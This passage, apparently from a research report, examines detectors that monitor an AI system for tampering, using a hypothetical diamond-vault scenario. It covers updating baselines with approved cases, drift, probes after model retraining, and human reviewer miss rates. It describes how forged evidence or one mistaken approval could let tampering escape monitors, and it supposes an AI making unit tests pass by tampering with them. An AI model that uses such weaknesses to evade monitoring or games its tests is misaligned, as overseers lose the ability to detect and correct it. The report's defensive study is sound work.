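Abbas and colleagues tested on toothbrushes whether the gain from absorption could come simply from having more labelled data. The loop without the gate reached an AUROC of 0.972 after an average of 12.6 labels. Labelling the same number of randomly chosen images and adding the normal ones gave 0.901. Adding every normal image in the pool gave 0.974, but someone would have to label all 29 images to find them. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the loop helps about as much as adding all the normal images, with 43 percent of the labels.

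The pool had about eight normal toothbrushes and the loop added an average of 7.6 images, so it added almost all of them, which helps explain why the figures of 0.972 and 0.974 are so close. The loop added so many because the percentile threshold falls after each approval, leaving another normal image above it.

The 43 percent is also an underestimate for a real factory, because the simulated reviewer saw only the detector's errors. A real reviewer would have to look at the correct alarms too. About 21 of the 29 toothbrushes in the pool were defective, and a useful detector should flag most of those.

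The researchers compared correcting errors in random order with choosing the error closest to the threshold, a common way to get more from a limited number of labels. They found no significant difference in final accuracy in any category. Choosing the closest error reached the maximum sooner for metal nuts, after an average of four corrections instead of nine. An earlier analysis of a single split had favoured random order in 9 of 11 categories, but the researchers withdrew that claim after running all 20 splits.

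### Corrections for missed defects

Inserting normal patches produced the whole gain for toothbrushes. When Abbas and colleagues allowed only corrections for missed defects, AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.814.

For each missed defect, the program found the patch farthest from its nearest bank entry and deleted the five entries closest to that patch, so that similar defects would score higher. But the detector scores patches by their average distance to nine entries, so the patch the program chose was often not the one that had set the image's score. Choosing the patch by the detector's own measure instead reduced AUROC from 0.811 to about 0.55 in a small test on one split, however many entries the program removed. A missed defect scores low because it resembles something normal, and deleting the normal entry also raises the scores of good items that resemble it.

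The next trial kept the defects in a second bank and scored each image by whether it was closer to the normal bank or the defect bank. AUROC dropped by 0.226 for pills and 0.299 for screws, and did not change measurably for cables. The defect bank, which drew on about 28 rejected images, caused large regions of normal appearance to be scored as defective, possibly because the reviewer labels a whole image and most of a defective pill looks like any other pill.

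Storing abnormal cases can work in other designs. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for medical images that keeps two collections of reviewed cases, one for conditions the diagnostic model knows and one for conditions outside its training. For each new image, the method finds the most similar case in each collection and adjusts the detector's score by the difference between the two similarities. The adjustment is larger if either similarity is very high. With simulated physicians reviewing at most 5 percent of cases, average AUROC across four benchmarks rose from 0.755 to 0.819. When the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar conditions, the detector missed 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, down from 73 percent but still far too many for a clinic to rely on it.

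Ye and colleagues describe each image with a single set of features and use the stored cases only to adjust a score that is already somewhat informative. Either difference might explain why their collection of abnormal cases helped while the factory's defect bank did not, but no experiment has compared the two designs. Ye and colleagues did not test the abnormal and approved collections separately, so the gain from approved cases alone is unknown. Their method scored each image before using its label, so no image's own label affected its score. As in the factory trial, the choice of cases to review mattered little, and choosing them at random, with the same adjustments, still reduced missed cases to 63 percent.

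### Adjusting the threshold from confirmed abnormal cases

The threshold method from *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* is the origin of the guarantee on missed cases mentioned earlier.

Let M(τ) be the share of abnormal cases that score at or below the threshold τ and therefore pass. The operators choose a limit α, such as 5 percent. At first the method flags everything. After each case, it estimates M(τ) from the abnormal cases that reviewers have confirmed, and picks the highest threshold for which

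M̂(τ) + ψ ≤ α,

where M̂(τ) is the estimate and ψ is a margin for error. Because reviewers check only a random share p of the cases that pass, the method gives each abnormal case they find there a weight of 1/p. If reviewers check one in five passed cases, each abnormal one they find counts as five.

An ordinary confidence interval would be too weak here, because it holds at one moment chosen in advance. The method chooses a new threshold after every case, and over thousands of choices an ordinary interval would probably fail at some point. The researchers use a bound based on the law of the iterated logarithm, which limits how far a running average can stray over its whole history. With N confirmed abnormal cases, L candidate thresholds and a permitted failure probability δ,

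ψ = √[(3c/N) (2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ))].

The factor c is 1 when every case is reviewed and grows as more of the evidence comes from random checks. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the method becomes more permissive as reviewers confirm more abnormal cases.

By the theorem, once N is large enough, the share of missed cases stays within the limit at all later times with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that cases arrive independently, that the kinds of case and their proportions do not change, that extreme scores are rare, and that the reviewers' labels are correct.

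The proven margin is very cautious. With a 5 percent limit on missed cases, δ = 0.2 and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formula requires about 16,600 confirmed abnormal cases before the detector can pass anything without review. In experiments, the researchers used the same formula with smaller constants, tuned in simulations of coin tosses, which reduced the requirement to about 354. The detector then began passing cases after about 1,770 arrivals if 20 percent of cases were abnormal, and after about 14,200 if 2.5 percent were. The theorem does not cover the smaller constants, but the detector using them kept missed cases below 5 percent in tests where the data did not change. On the same family of image benchmarks, a fixed threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images can miss 60 to 96 percent of abnormal ones.

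This would be hard to use in the vault. If one case in 10,000 involved tampering, reviewers would have to examine about 3.5 million cases to confirm 354 cases of tampering. Approved inspections would not speed this up, since only confirmed abnormal cases enter the estimate. After a thousand approved inspections and no confirmed theft, reviewers would still have to examine every case.

A change in normal activity alone does not affect the share of missed cases, but a new kind of tampering can, and the guarantee then no longer holds. Operators can adapt by estimating this share from only the most recent few thousand abnormal cases. Using fewer cases makes the estimate react faster but widens the margin, so the detector passes fewer normal cases without review. Operators can also restart the method once the estimate is clearly above the limit.

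### Adjusting the score as well

Changing the threshold does not change the order of the scores. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore retrained the score as well, using the confirmed abnormal cases. They trained a small neural network to separate these cases from the original normal data, then set a new threshold for the retrained score. They did not add approved normal cases to that data, so their method is also an alternative to absorption.

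A revised version, *ASAT*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In tests with everyday photographs, both versions eventually accepted more normal images than adjusting the threshold alone, while keeping missed cases below 5 percent. The gain was over 40 percent when the full method and threshold adjustment started from the same score. Early on, the full method accepted fewer normal images because it needs more confirmed cases to allow for changes in the score. After a switch to abnormal images that looked more like normal ones, missed cases temporarily exceeded the 5 percent limit. In one such test, they rose further than with threshold adjustment alone because the retrained score had specialised in the earlier kind of abnormal image.

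In the 2025 version, Yamada and colleagues stated the guarantee for the method as they ran it. The 2026 version proves it only for a variant that estimates missed cases from data collected after the latest retraining. The original method trains and tests the score on the same abnormal cases, which can make the score look better than it is, much as the factory detector looked better on images already in its bank. The safer variant keeps the old score in use until reviewers have confirmed enough new cases to set a threshold for its replacement. *ASAT* reports experiments only for the original method, again with a tuned margin, so the trials do not test the variant with the proof.

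### Conditions the trials left out

Benchmark labels replaced human reviewers in all of these trials. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound, because real reviewers get tired and disagree about ambiguous cases. A wrong label can be especially damaging in a small bank, which is also where absorption helped most. Yamada and colleagues suggest that existing statistical corrections for unreliable labels could extend their method, but they did not test any. Such corrections would need a good estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. In the vault, that estimate would be difficult to get if a thief had prepared the evidence the reviewer checks.

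None of the abnormal cases changed in response to the detector either. A scratched screw looks no more like an approved one after the factory updates its bank, but a thief who learns that inspections no longer raise an alarm can fake an inspection. In some MVTec cable images, the wires are in the wrong positions although every small patch looks normal. The detector examines patches, so adding more of them to the bank cannot teach it the correct arrangement. Tampering in which each step looks familiar could escape a detector in the same way.

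The trials also used detectors to judge photographs, not to monitor an AI system for tampering. Those detectors used image features from neural networks, whereas a mechanistic detector examines the activations of the model under suspicion. In the medical and threshold trials, the detector was supposed to flag every image from outside the known categories, so there were no benign new cases to absorb. By that standard, flagging the vault's first inspection would count as a success. The factory trial included harmless images that the detector should learn to accept, but they showed ordinary variation in a product rather than a new way of reaching a good result.

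The vault programs that Roger and colleagues wrote could support a closer test. Researchers could absorb genuine programs that contain an unfamiliar action, then use held-out programs with the same action to measure how many fewer genuine ones the detector flags and how many more tampered ones it misses.

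## Changes in the world and in the monitored model

The factory trial drew its trusted, reviewed and held-out photographs from one fixed collection. A deployed baseline has to stay useful for months or years, while the vault's routines change and the developer retrains the AI system. A case that was correctly approved in April can make the detector less accurate in October, so operators have to decide which cases to add and which to stop trusting.

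### Two kinds of drift

Let x be the features of a case and y its true status, normal or tampered. Their joint probability is

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

Concept drift is a change in this probability over time. P(x) describes how often each kind of case occurs, and P(y | x) describes what a case with those features means. If the insurer starts asking for inspections every week instead of every month, P(x) changes. If the insurer cancels the inspections and a guard lifts the diamond anyway, P(y | x) changes, because the record looks just like one of an approved inspection but is now much more likely to be of a theft. Operators can deal with a change in P(x) by adding cases to the baseline, but a change in P(y | x) may require them to remove cases.

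Han, Wang and colleagues (*Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, 2023) and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, 2024) focus on changes in P(y | x) because, they argue, a change in P(x) alone does not make a model less accurate. That is true of a classifier that already gives the right answer for every possible input, but a detector that flags whatever its baseline lacks can become less accurate when only P(x) changes. For example, the vault's first inspection changed only P(x), since it would have been just as harmless a month earlier, but the detector still flagged it.

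Drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Han and colleagues found sudden and gradual drift in logs from a Chinese power-grid company. After a system update, one device started its services in a different order, and its logs changed abruptly. Another device's logs changed gradually as the number of users and their use of file transfers changed. Login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory show recurring drift. One user could log in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth.

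### What a drift test reports

A drift test compares a recent batch of cases with older ones. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024) sorts these tests into three groups: those that track the detector's error rate, those that compare the distributions of old and new data, and those that combine several tests. Unlike comparing distributions, tracking the error rate requires labels, which in the vault are reviewers' decisions.

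Suppose the operators compare the scores of 1,000 trusted cases with those of 1,000 cases from the latest month, and 80 of the new cases score higher than any trusted one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Zhang and colleagues use, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. The gap here is at least 0.08, which is above the threshold of about 0.061 for detecting drift at the usual 5 percent level with samples of this size. The result would be the same whether the 80 cases were inspections or thefts with the same scores.

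The test can also miss a serious change. If only 50 of the new cases were thefts and nothing else had changed, the gap would be about 0.05, and the test would probably not detect any drift. Operators still need the detector to find individual cases, and they need a reviewer to judge them.

In some settings, operators should expect drift to be hostile. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly adversarial, affecting both attacks and the normal activity around them. An operator who updates the baseline whenever a test detects drift may therefore be adapting it to an attack.

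### Learning the new and keeping the old

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on data that arrive over time. Its central difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data can erase what the model learned from old data. Common remedies include replaying stored examples, penalising changes to important parameters, and training the updated model to match its earlier outputs. These remedies also protect old knowledge that has become wrong.

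Zhang and colleagues built a network-intrusion detector that keeps a memory of fixed size and runs a drift test before each update. If the test finds no drift, the detector replaces only as many old cases as there are new labelled ones. If the test finds drift, the detector discards every old case that no longer helps to represent the new data. Reviewers label 1 percent of incoming cases, and when that is too few to refill the memory, the detector labels the rest itself.

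On NSL-KDD, a public set of network records, the method was 90.5 percent accurate, compared with 84.5 percent for a detector that was never updated. Four of the five other continual-learning methods did worse than no update. These methods had only 50 new labels per update, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two of them could not learn from so few without disturbing what they had already learned.

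On the other dataset, UNSW-NB15, accuracy rose from 81.8 to 90.3 percent, but the share of attacks the detector missed also rose, from 0.8 to 6.1 percent. The published figures imply that false alarms fell from about 40 to about 14 percent of normal traffic, which outweighed the extra missed attacks in the accuracy score. The vault's operators might not accept that tradeoff, since one missed theft can do more harm than many unnecessary reviews.

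Discarding outdated cases raised accuracy by about 1.4 points on the first dataset and 1 point on the second. Choosing which new cases to label raised it more, by 2.7 and 3.7 points. These detectors were trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, so the figures may not apply to a baseline that contains only normal cases.

### Growing, replacing or dividing the baseline

The simplest policy is to add every approved case and remove nothing. This keeps rare routines in the baseline, but it also keeps cases that were once normal and are now suspicious. If the insurer cancels the inspections, the old approvals will continue to lower the anomaly score of anyone who lifts the diamond. Han and colleagues found a milder example in the logs of a supercomputer, where a normal message about generating core files was common early on and later disappeared. If the baseline still contains that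 message, the detector will accept its return as normal, even though the return should probably be investigated.

Operators can instead replace old cases with new ones. If they keep only the last 90 days, a yearly inspection will raise an alarm every time. Random replacement can also lose rare routines. Suppose a baseline of 1,000 cases contains two inspections, and each new case replaces a randomly chosen old one. After 1,000 replacements, each inspection has about a 37 percent chance of remaining, and there is about a 40 percent chance that both are gone. The program cannot distinguish a rare case from an obsolete one unless somebody has recorded why the case was acceptable. Age alone is therefore a poor reason to delete a case, and rules for expiry and re-review have to account for this.

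A third policy is to keep separate baselines for different periods or tasks, such as one for ordinary days and another for inspection days. This suits recurring drift, because the operators can reuse an old baseline when its conditions return. It also prevents an approved inspection from making the detector less sensitive on ordinary days. But each baseline has fewer cases, so a single approval changes it more, as the Gaussian update formula showed.

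A detector with separate baselines also needs a reliable way to decide which one applies. If it takes the day's type from the vault's calendar, a thief who can edit the calendar can choose the more lenient baseline. The detector should instead use evidence that the monitored system and its operators on duty cannot change, such as a booking confirmed directly with the insurer.

### OWAD, a reviewed update in four steps

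Han and colleagues built OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) to update a detector when normal behaviour changes, with as little human labelling as possible. It works with detectors trained only on normal data.

OWAD begins by calibrating the scores. A detector may give almost every case a normality score between 0.9 and 1, which makes changes hard to see. OWAD replaces the score f(x) with

C(f(x)) = the share of trusted cases that score below f(x).

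A calibrated score of 0.8 means that 80 percent of trusted cases look less normal than the case being scored. The program fits a rising curve to these shares, so calibration does not change the order of the cases. The calibrated scores of the trusted cases then spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so a cluster of new cases near 0 stands out.

The next step tests for a shift. OWAD sorts the old and new calibrated scores into histograms and measures how much they differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

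D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(b) log[P(b)/Q(b)], summed over the bins b,

where P(b) and Q(b) are the shares of each sample in bin b. To judge whether D is large, the program repeatedly shuffles all the cases into two random groups and recalculates it. If few shuffles produce a divergence as large as the real one, OWAD reports a shift. In a test on network traffic that had shifted, this gave a p-value of 0.13 with uncalibrated scores, too high to count as a shift at the usual 0.05 cut-off, and 0.00 after calibration.

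OWAD then chooses which cases people should label. It gives every old and new case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

L_acc + λ₁ L_lab + λ₂ L_det.

The first term is small when the selected cases together reproduce the new histogram. The second favours old cases, which already have labels, over new ones, which analysts would have to check. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1 so that the selection is clear. Analysts check the selected new cases and remove any real anomalies. OWAD also selects new cases whose scores fall outside the range of the old cases' scores.

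A low weight marks an old case as out of date, but no reviewer has confirmed this. The weights depend only on calibrated scores, so the optimisation cannot treat an approved inspection as more or less obsolete than an ordinary night with the same score. Reviewers in the labelling step therefore check only additions, and a statistical rule determines which old cases are forgotten.

The last step updates the detector's parameters. OWAD minimises

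L′ = L + λ₃ Σᵢ Ωᵢ (θᵢ′ − θᵢ)²,

where L is the detector's usual training loss and θᵢ and θᵢ′ are the old and new values of parameter i. Ωᵢ is large when the parameter strongly affects the detector's output on old cases that still have high weights. Those parameters stay close to their old values, while parameters that matter mainly for outdated cases can move. A memory bank has no trained parameters to protect in this way, but its operators could do something similar by keeping the high-weight cases and dropping the others.

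### What OWAD's labels bought

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on three kinds of security data: ten years of traffic to decoy computers in and around Kyoto University, 214 days of supercomputer logs, and 58 days of logins at Los Alamos. They judged that it was enough to label 10 percent of the new cases in the traffic data, 30 percent in the logs, and 5 percent in the logins. For the traffic data, that meant 5,000 records once a year. For the logs, it meant fewer than 1,000 entries in the first round, because many were identical.

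The researchers compared the methods on the log data with up to 30 percent of new cases labelled. After one update, OWAD reduced false alarms in the first test period from 2,404 to 1,491 and missed anomalies from 135 to 120. Two periods later, without another update, it raised 2,519 false alarms, compared with 6,585 for the original detector. An adapted version of TRANSCENDENT, a method from malware detection, cut false alarms in the first period to 1,508, almost as much as OWAD, but missed 552 anomalies.

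The last step seems to matter most for the logs. When the researchers kept OWAD's choice of cases but retrained the detector on old and new cases together, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.50 two periods later, compared with 0.65 with OWAD's own update. For the network and login data, the two methods differed by at most 0.03 on a different measure, AUROC.

Updating earlier also worked better. The log detector scored about 0.65 in the third period if OWAD had updated it in the first period, but less than 0.45 if the only update came in the second. Han and colleagues suggest that drift grows over time and becomes harder to correct. That is a reason to review new cases promptly, although the evidence comes from one dataset that they describe as extremely irregular.

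They also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on the power-grid logs mentioned above. The table shows the number of false alarms on three representative devices. For two of them, OWAD reported a shift in week 9 and updated the detector. The researchers tested the detector again nine weeks later.

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, original detector | Week 18, detector updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
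| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The reductions of 91 and 97 percent persisted on later data. For device A, OWAD selected about 200 logs, which an operator labeled and explained in around half an hour. OWAD's drift test found no shift on that device even in week 18, when false alarms had risen more than fivefold from a low starting point.

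The trial cannot show whether OWAD missed more attacks, because nobody knew which attacks had occurred. Some of the new normal logs appeared because operators forgot to close a service they had started. An analyst has to decide whether to treat such logs as normal from then on, since an intruder might also leave a service running. Han and colleagues did not study wrong labels or attacks on OWAD itself.

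### Updating without review

*Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi, 2025) later replaced the analyst's labels with the detector's own and reported F-scores up to 11.72 percent better than OWAD's. The comparison was uneven because the new detector was trained on known attacks, while OWAD's was trained only on normal traffic. In one of the two test settings, about 98 percent of the normal records were synthetic because there were too few real ones. The result does not establish that a detector can work without review when the attacks are unknown.

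A detector that selects its own normal cases will tend to select those it already fits well. *When Normality Shifts* (Huang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts unlabelled cases by score, then updates the model to fit the confidently normal ones and to keep fitting the confidently abnormal ones badly. Across 15 datasets, with some kinds of normal case left out of training, its average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.639, compared with 0.607 for the best of 15 other methods. On one set of handwritten digits, however, it scored 0.096 while another method scored 0.558. In the vault, the first inspection scores far above the threshold, so such a method could put it in the abnormal group and make later inspections look even more suspicious. A theft that looks ordinary could join the normal group without review. *CANDI* (2026) instead adds small modules that adjust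 incoming data to resemble the original normal data, while preserving what the detector learned before. But an adjustment that makes a new routine look familiar could also make tampering look familiar.

Even perfect review would not guarantee a better detector. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) used benchmark labels to ensure that time-series detectors updated only on normal cases. Detection clearly improved in 90 of 180 runs. The median change in the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.003, and changes ranged from −0.22 to +0.58. On one dataset, Daphnet, all 20 combinations of settings did worse. Correct approvals can make a detector worse, as with the grid images in the factory trial, so operators need the held-out check even if they trust their reviewers completely.

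### When the developer retrains the monitored model

After the monitored model is retrained, the stored mean and covariance still describe its old version. Even a moderate change to the model can then cause false alarms on almost every case.

Suppose retraining shifts each of 1,000 uncorrelated activations by half its standard deviation, while the inputs and the vault stay the same. Before retraining, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal case was 1,000, and if the activations were Gaussian, a threshold of about 1,074 flagged 5 percent of normal cases. If the detector keeps the old mean and covariance, the average rises to 1,250 and the same threshold flags more than 99 percent of normal cases.

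The best recent evidence concerns linear probes, classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models without changing the probes, and tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample.

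Quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, did little damage, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9 percent of those combinations. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added sets of parameters, caused a fall that large in about 43 percent of combinations, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54 percent. Even a small fall in AUROC could accompany a practical loss. For high-stakes situations, the median fall was only 0.014, but at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the median share of cases the probe caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

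*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model and the other the developer's chat version. The direction in activation space that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those used to train the probes.

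The results may conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words. Duan used the same set for his refusal probe, the most stable of his four. It had a large fall in only 8 percent of combinations, compared with 57 percent for his personal information probe. How well a monitor works after an update seems to depend heavily on what it monitors, so a successful test of one probe is weak evidence that another will work.

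A probe can also rank prompts about as well as before and still need a new threshold. Tsatsos tested the original probes, with their thresholds unchanged, on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of these prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the models trained on another model's reasoning, although AUROC had barely moved.

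The information that a probe needs usually remains in the model after an update, but in a different form. When Duan retrained his probes on the updated models, they recovered most of their lost performance. In a smaller test, realigning the activations without new labels fixed all 111 combinations that needed repair. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports a similar result for probes moved from a small language model to a larger one. These probes worked reasonably well on most datasets but not on code or language identification, where retraining restored their performance.

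All of these probes learned from labelled examples of two classes. A detector that learns only from normal cases may be more fragile, because the Mahalanobis distance responds to changes in every direction, while a probe responds only to changes that affect its weighted sum. The detector's operators should recompute the baseline from the stored inputs and set the threshold again. They should do the same for the frozen core, the unchanged copy of the original trusted cases that they keep for comparison.

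When the inputs are run again through a retrained model, it may do something different from what the reviewer approved, a problem that does not arise with photographs of screws. Suppose an approved case is a programming task that the old model solved properly. If the retrained model makes the unit tests pass by tampering with them, running the task again and storing the new activations adds a case of tampering to the trusted baseline, although the reviewer approved only the old model's solution.

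Operators can reduce this risk by comparing the two models' outputs on every trusted input and sending the cases that differ back to a reviewer. With 1,000 trusted cases and a 5 percent rate of difference, that means 50 reviews per model update. Programming tasks may need more, because two correct solutions rarely match line by line. The comparison would miss a case in which both models predict the same vault footage but the new one does so for a different reason. Operators could look for such cases by keeping the old model and its detector running for a while and examining new cases on which the two detectors give different results.

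## How mistaken approvals enter the baseline and what they cost

Every kind of absorption, including a second review after a model update, relies on reviewers to recognise tampering. Reviewers will sometimes miss it, and a tampered case will enter the baseline.

### The tampered share of absorbed cases

Let p be the share of flagged cases that are tampered, e the chance that a reviewer approves a tampered case, and a the chance that the reviewer approves a benign one. A flagged case is both tampered and approved with probability pe, and both benign and approved with probability (1 − p)a. Only approved cases enter the baseline, so the tampered share of absorbed cases is

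pe / [pe + (1 − p)a].

Suppose the vault's detector flags 1,000 cases, of which 1 percent are tampered, and reviewers approve 10 percent of the tampered cases and 95 percent of the benign ones. On average, they approve one of the ten tampered cases and about 940 of the 990 benign ones, so about 0.11 percent of the cases added to the baseline are tampered. If the baseline started with 1,000 clean cases, tampered cases make up about half that percentage of the whole baseline. That share rises toward 0.11 percent if new approvals gradually replace the original cases.

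Even at 0.11 percent, there is a good chance that at least one tampered case enters the baseline. If k of the flagged cases are tampered, that chance is 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ, or 65 percent for ten cases. The table shows how the figures change with p and e when reviewers approve 95 percent of benign cases.

| Tampered share of flagged cases (p) | Tampered cases that reviewers approve (e) | Tampered cases absorbed per 1,000 flagged | Tampered share of absorbed cases | Chance that at least one gets in |
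|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 1 | 0.11% | 65% |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 0.32% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 9.5 | 1% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, reviewers approve tampered and benign cases equally often, so the cases added to the baseline contain the same share of tampering as the flagged ones. A thief could cause this by preparing the evidence that reviewers check.

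### Requiring a second approval

If two reviewers must both approve a case and their errors are independent, a tampered case enters the baseline with probability e², or 1 percent. The chance that at least one of ten tampered cases enters falls from 65 percent with one reviewer to about 10 percent with two. However, both reviewers approve only about 90 percent of benign cases, so about 47 more benign cases per 1,000 flagged stay out of the baseline.

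Most of this gain disappears if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between their errors on tampered cases. Both approve a tampered case with probability

e² + r e(1 − e).

With r = 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten tampered cases gets into the baseline is about 25 percent. It rises to 43 percent with r = 0.5 and is back to 65 percent with r = 1. The vault's two reviewers would probably look at the same appraiser's certificate. Suppose one tampered case in ten comes with a forged certificate that fools every reviewer, and every reviewer catches the other nine. Each reviewer then has an error rate of 10 percent, and the second never catches a case that the first missed.

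Safety-critical industries often rely on a second inspector, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes for baggage screening. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* provides some evidence on shared errors, from an experiment in which people searched the same images for a target twice. With one type of image, people repeated the same kind of miss 12.8 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced 6.8 percent. With another type, repeated misses were about as common as chance predicts. The same person looked both times, so these figures do not measure how often two reviewers err together. If two reviewers' errors overlapped as much as in the first type of image, the vault's 10 percent would become about 17 percent.

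Working as a pair may not help. In one of seven earlier experiments described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, two people searching together found no more rare targets than people searching alone.

### Why the first mistake hides later ones

When a reviewer wrongly rejects a harmless inspection, the next inspection raises another alarm and gets another review, so the mistake has a good chance of being corrected. A mistaken approval is less likely to be corrected because it lowers the score of similar tampering, and if that score falls below the threshold, no reviewer sees the tampering.

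Suppose a thief uses the same method 100 times, and reviewers mistakenly approve about one in ten of the attempts they see. With a fixed baseline, every attempt raises an alarm and goes to a reviewer, so about ten get through. If operators instead add approved cases to the baseline, and a single one is enough to bring later attempts below the alarm threshold, reviewers reject nine attempts on average before they approve one. About 91 then get through, all but one without review.

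This calculation assumes that the rejections have no other consequences. A human thief would probably be arrested after the first rejection, but an AI system that has learned to tamper may repeat the method on many tasks until somebody retrains it. The calculation also depends on the detector. One approval hardly changes a Gaussian baseline of 10,000 cases, so reviewers would get more chances to notice the pattern. A nearest-neighbour detector may accept the method after a single approval.

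Adding a mistakenly approved case to the baseline may improve the operators' own statistics. The number of alarms falls, as they hoped, and the reviewers' measured error rate can fall too. Suppose half of all tampering is crude and reviewers always reject it, while the other half is persuasive and they approve a fifth of it. At first, they wrongly approve 10 percent of all tampering. Once the operators add a persuasive case to the baseline, only crude tampering still raises alarms. The reviewers reject all of it, so an audit of flagged cases would put their error rate at zero. To find the mistake, somebody would have to examine cases that raised no alarm or reopen old approvals.

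### How often people miss rare events

The 10 percent error rate is an assumption, and people may do much worse when tampering is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

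Operators may underestimate the reviewers' miss rate, e, if they measure it on a test set with far more tampered cases than reviewers normally see. Suppose 1 percent of flagged cases are tampered, or 10 in every 1,000. If reviewers miss 7 percent of tampered cases on a test set where half the cases are tampered, operators may expect to add 0.7 tampered cases to the baseline per 1,000 flagged. If the same reviewers miss 30 percent at the normal 1 percent rate, they will add 3.

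Later studies have found the same pattern with other tasks and with professionals. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe miss rates that rise from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists who read mammograms. According to the trade-press summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30 percent of cancers during normal clinical work, but 12 percent of the same cancers when cancer was common in the set.

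Misses may be even more common for types of target that almost never appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Reviewers in the vault could recognise familiar kinds of tampering well and still miss a new one.

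Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to a change in how much evidence people require before they report a target. They use signal detection theory, which separates this criterion from the ability to tell targets from other things. Suppose the evidence of tampering in a benign case follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in a tampered case the mean is d′. A reviewer approves a case when the evidence is below a criterion k, so

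a = Φ(k) and e = Φ(k − d′),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. The rates in the vault example, 95 and 10 percent, correspond to k = 1.64 and d′ = 2.93. If rarity leads the reviewer to raise k by 0.75, the reviewer approves 99 percent of benign cases and 30 percent of tampered ones. The reviewer is no worse at telling them apart, and approves more harmless cases than before, but lets in three times as much tampering.

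The size of this shift may depend on feedback. Several studies that Caruso and colleagues discuss found it only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. This was true of drivers watching for road hazards, people checking whether two photographs showed the same stranger, and the novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. In *Hip fracture or not?*, specialists were more reluctant to report fractures when fractures were rare, while doctors from other fields reported them more readily. The vault's reviewers seldom find out whether an approval was correct, so they may be less affected than the laboratory figures suggest, although they do see that almost every alarm has an innocent explanation.

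*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on a comparison of 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10 or 50 percent of the time. If wandering attention causes mistaken approvals, a second review should catch many of them, because two people's attention probably wanders at different moments. A second review will catch fewer if both reviewers have come to expect harmless cases and require strong evidence before rejecting one.

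These experiments do not measure e for the vault. The detector has already flagged one suspicious case for the reviewer, so stopping a search too early matters less than it does with an X-ray of a suitcase. The reviewer also has time to telephone the appraiser. The photograph-matching task is probably the closest comparison, since people doing it also have to judge whether something is what it appears to be.

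### Too many alerts, and advice from machines

In network security, many flagged cases are not real attacks, though estimates vary widely. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which nearly 99 percent of alerts were false alarms, and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45 percent. It says security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Reviewing 10,000 alerts at three minutes each would take 500 hours, or more than 60 eight-hour shifts.

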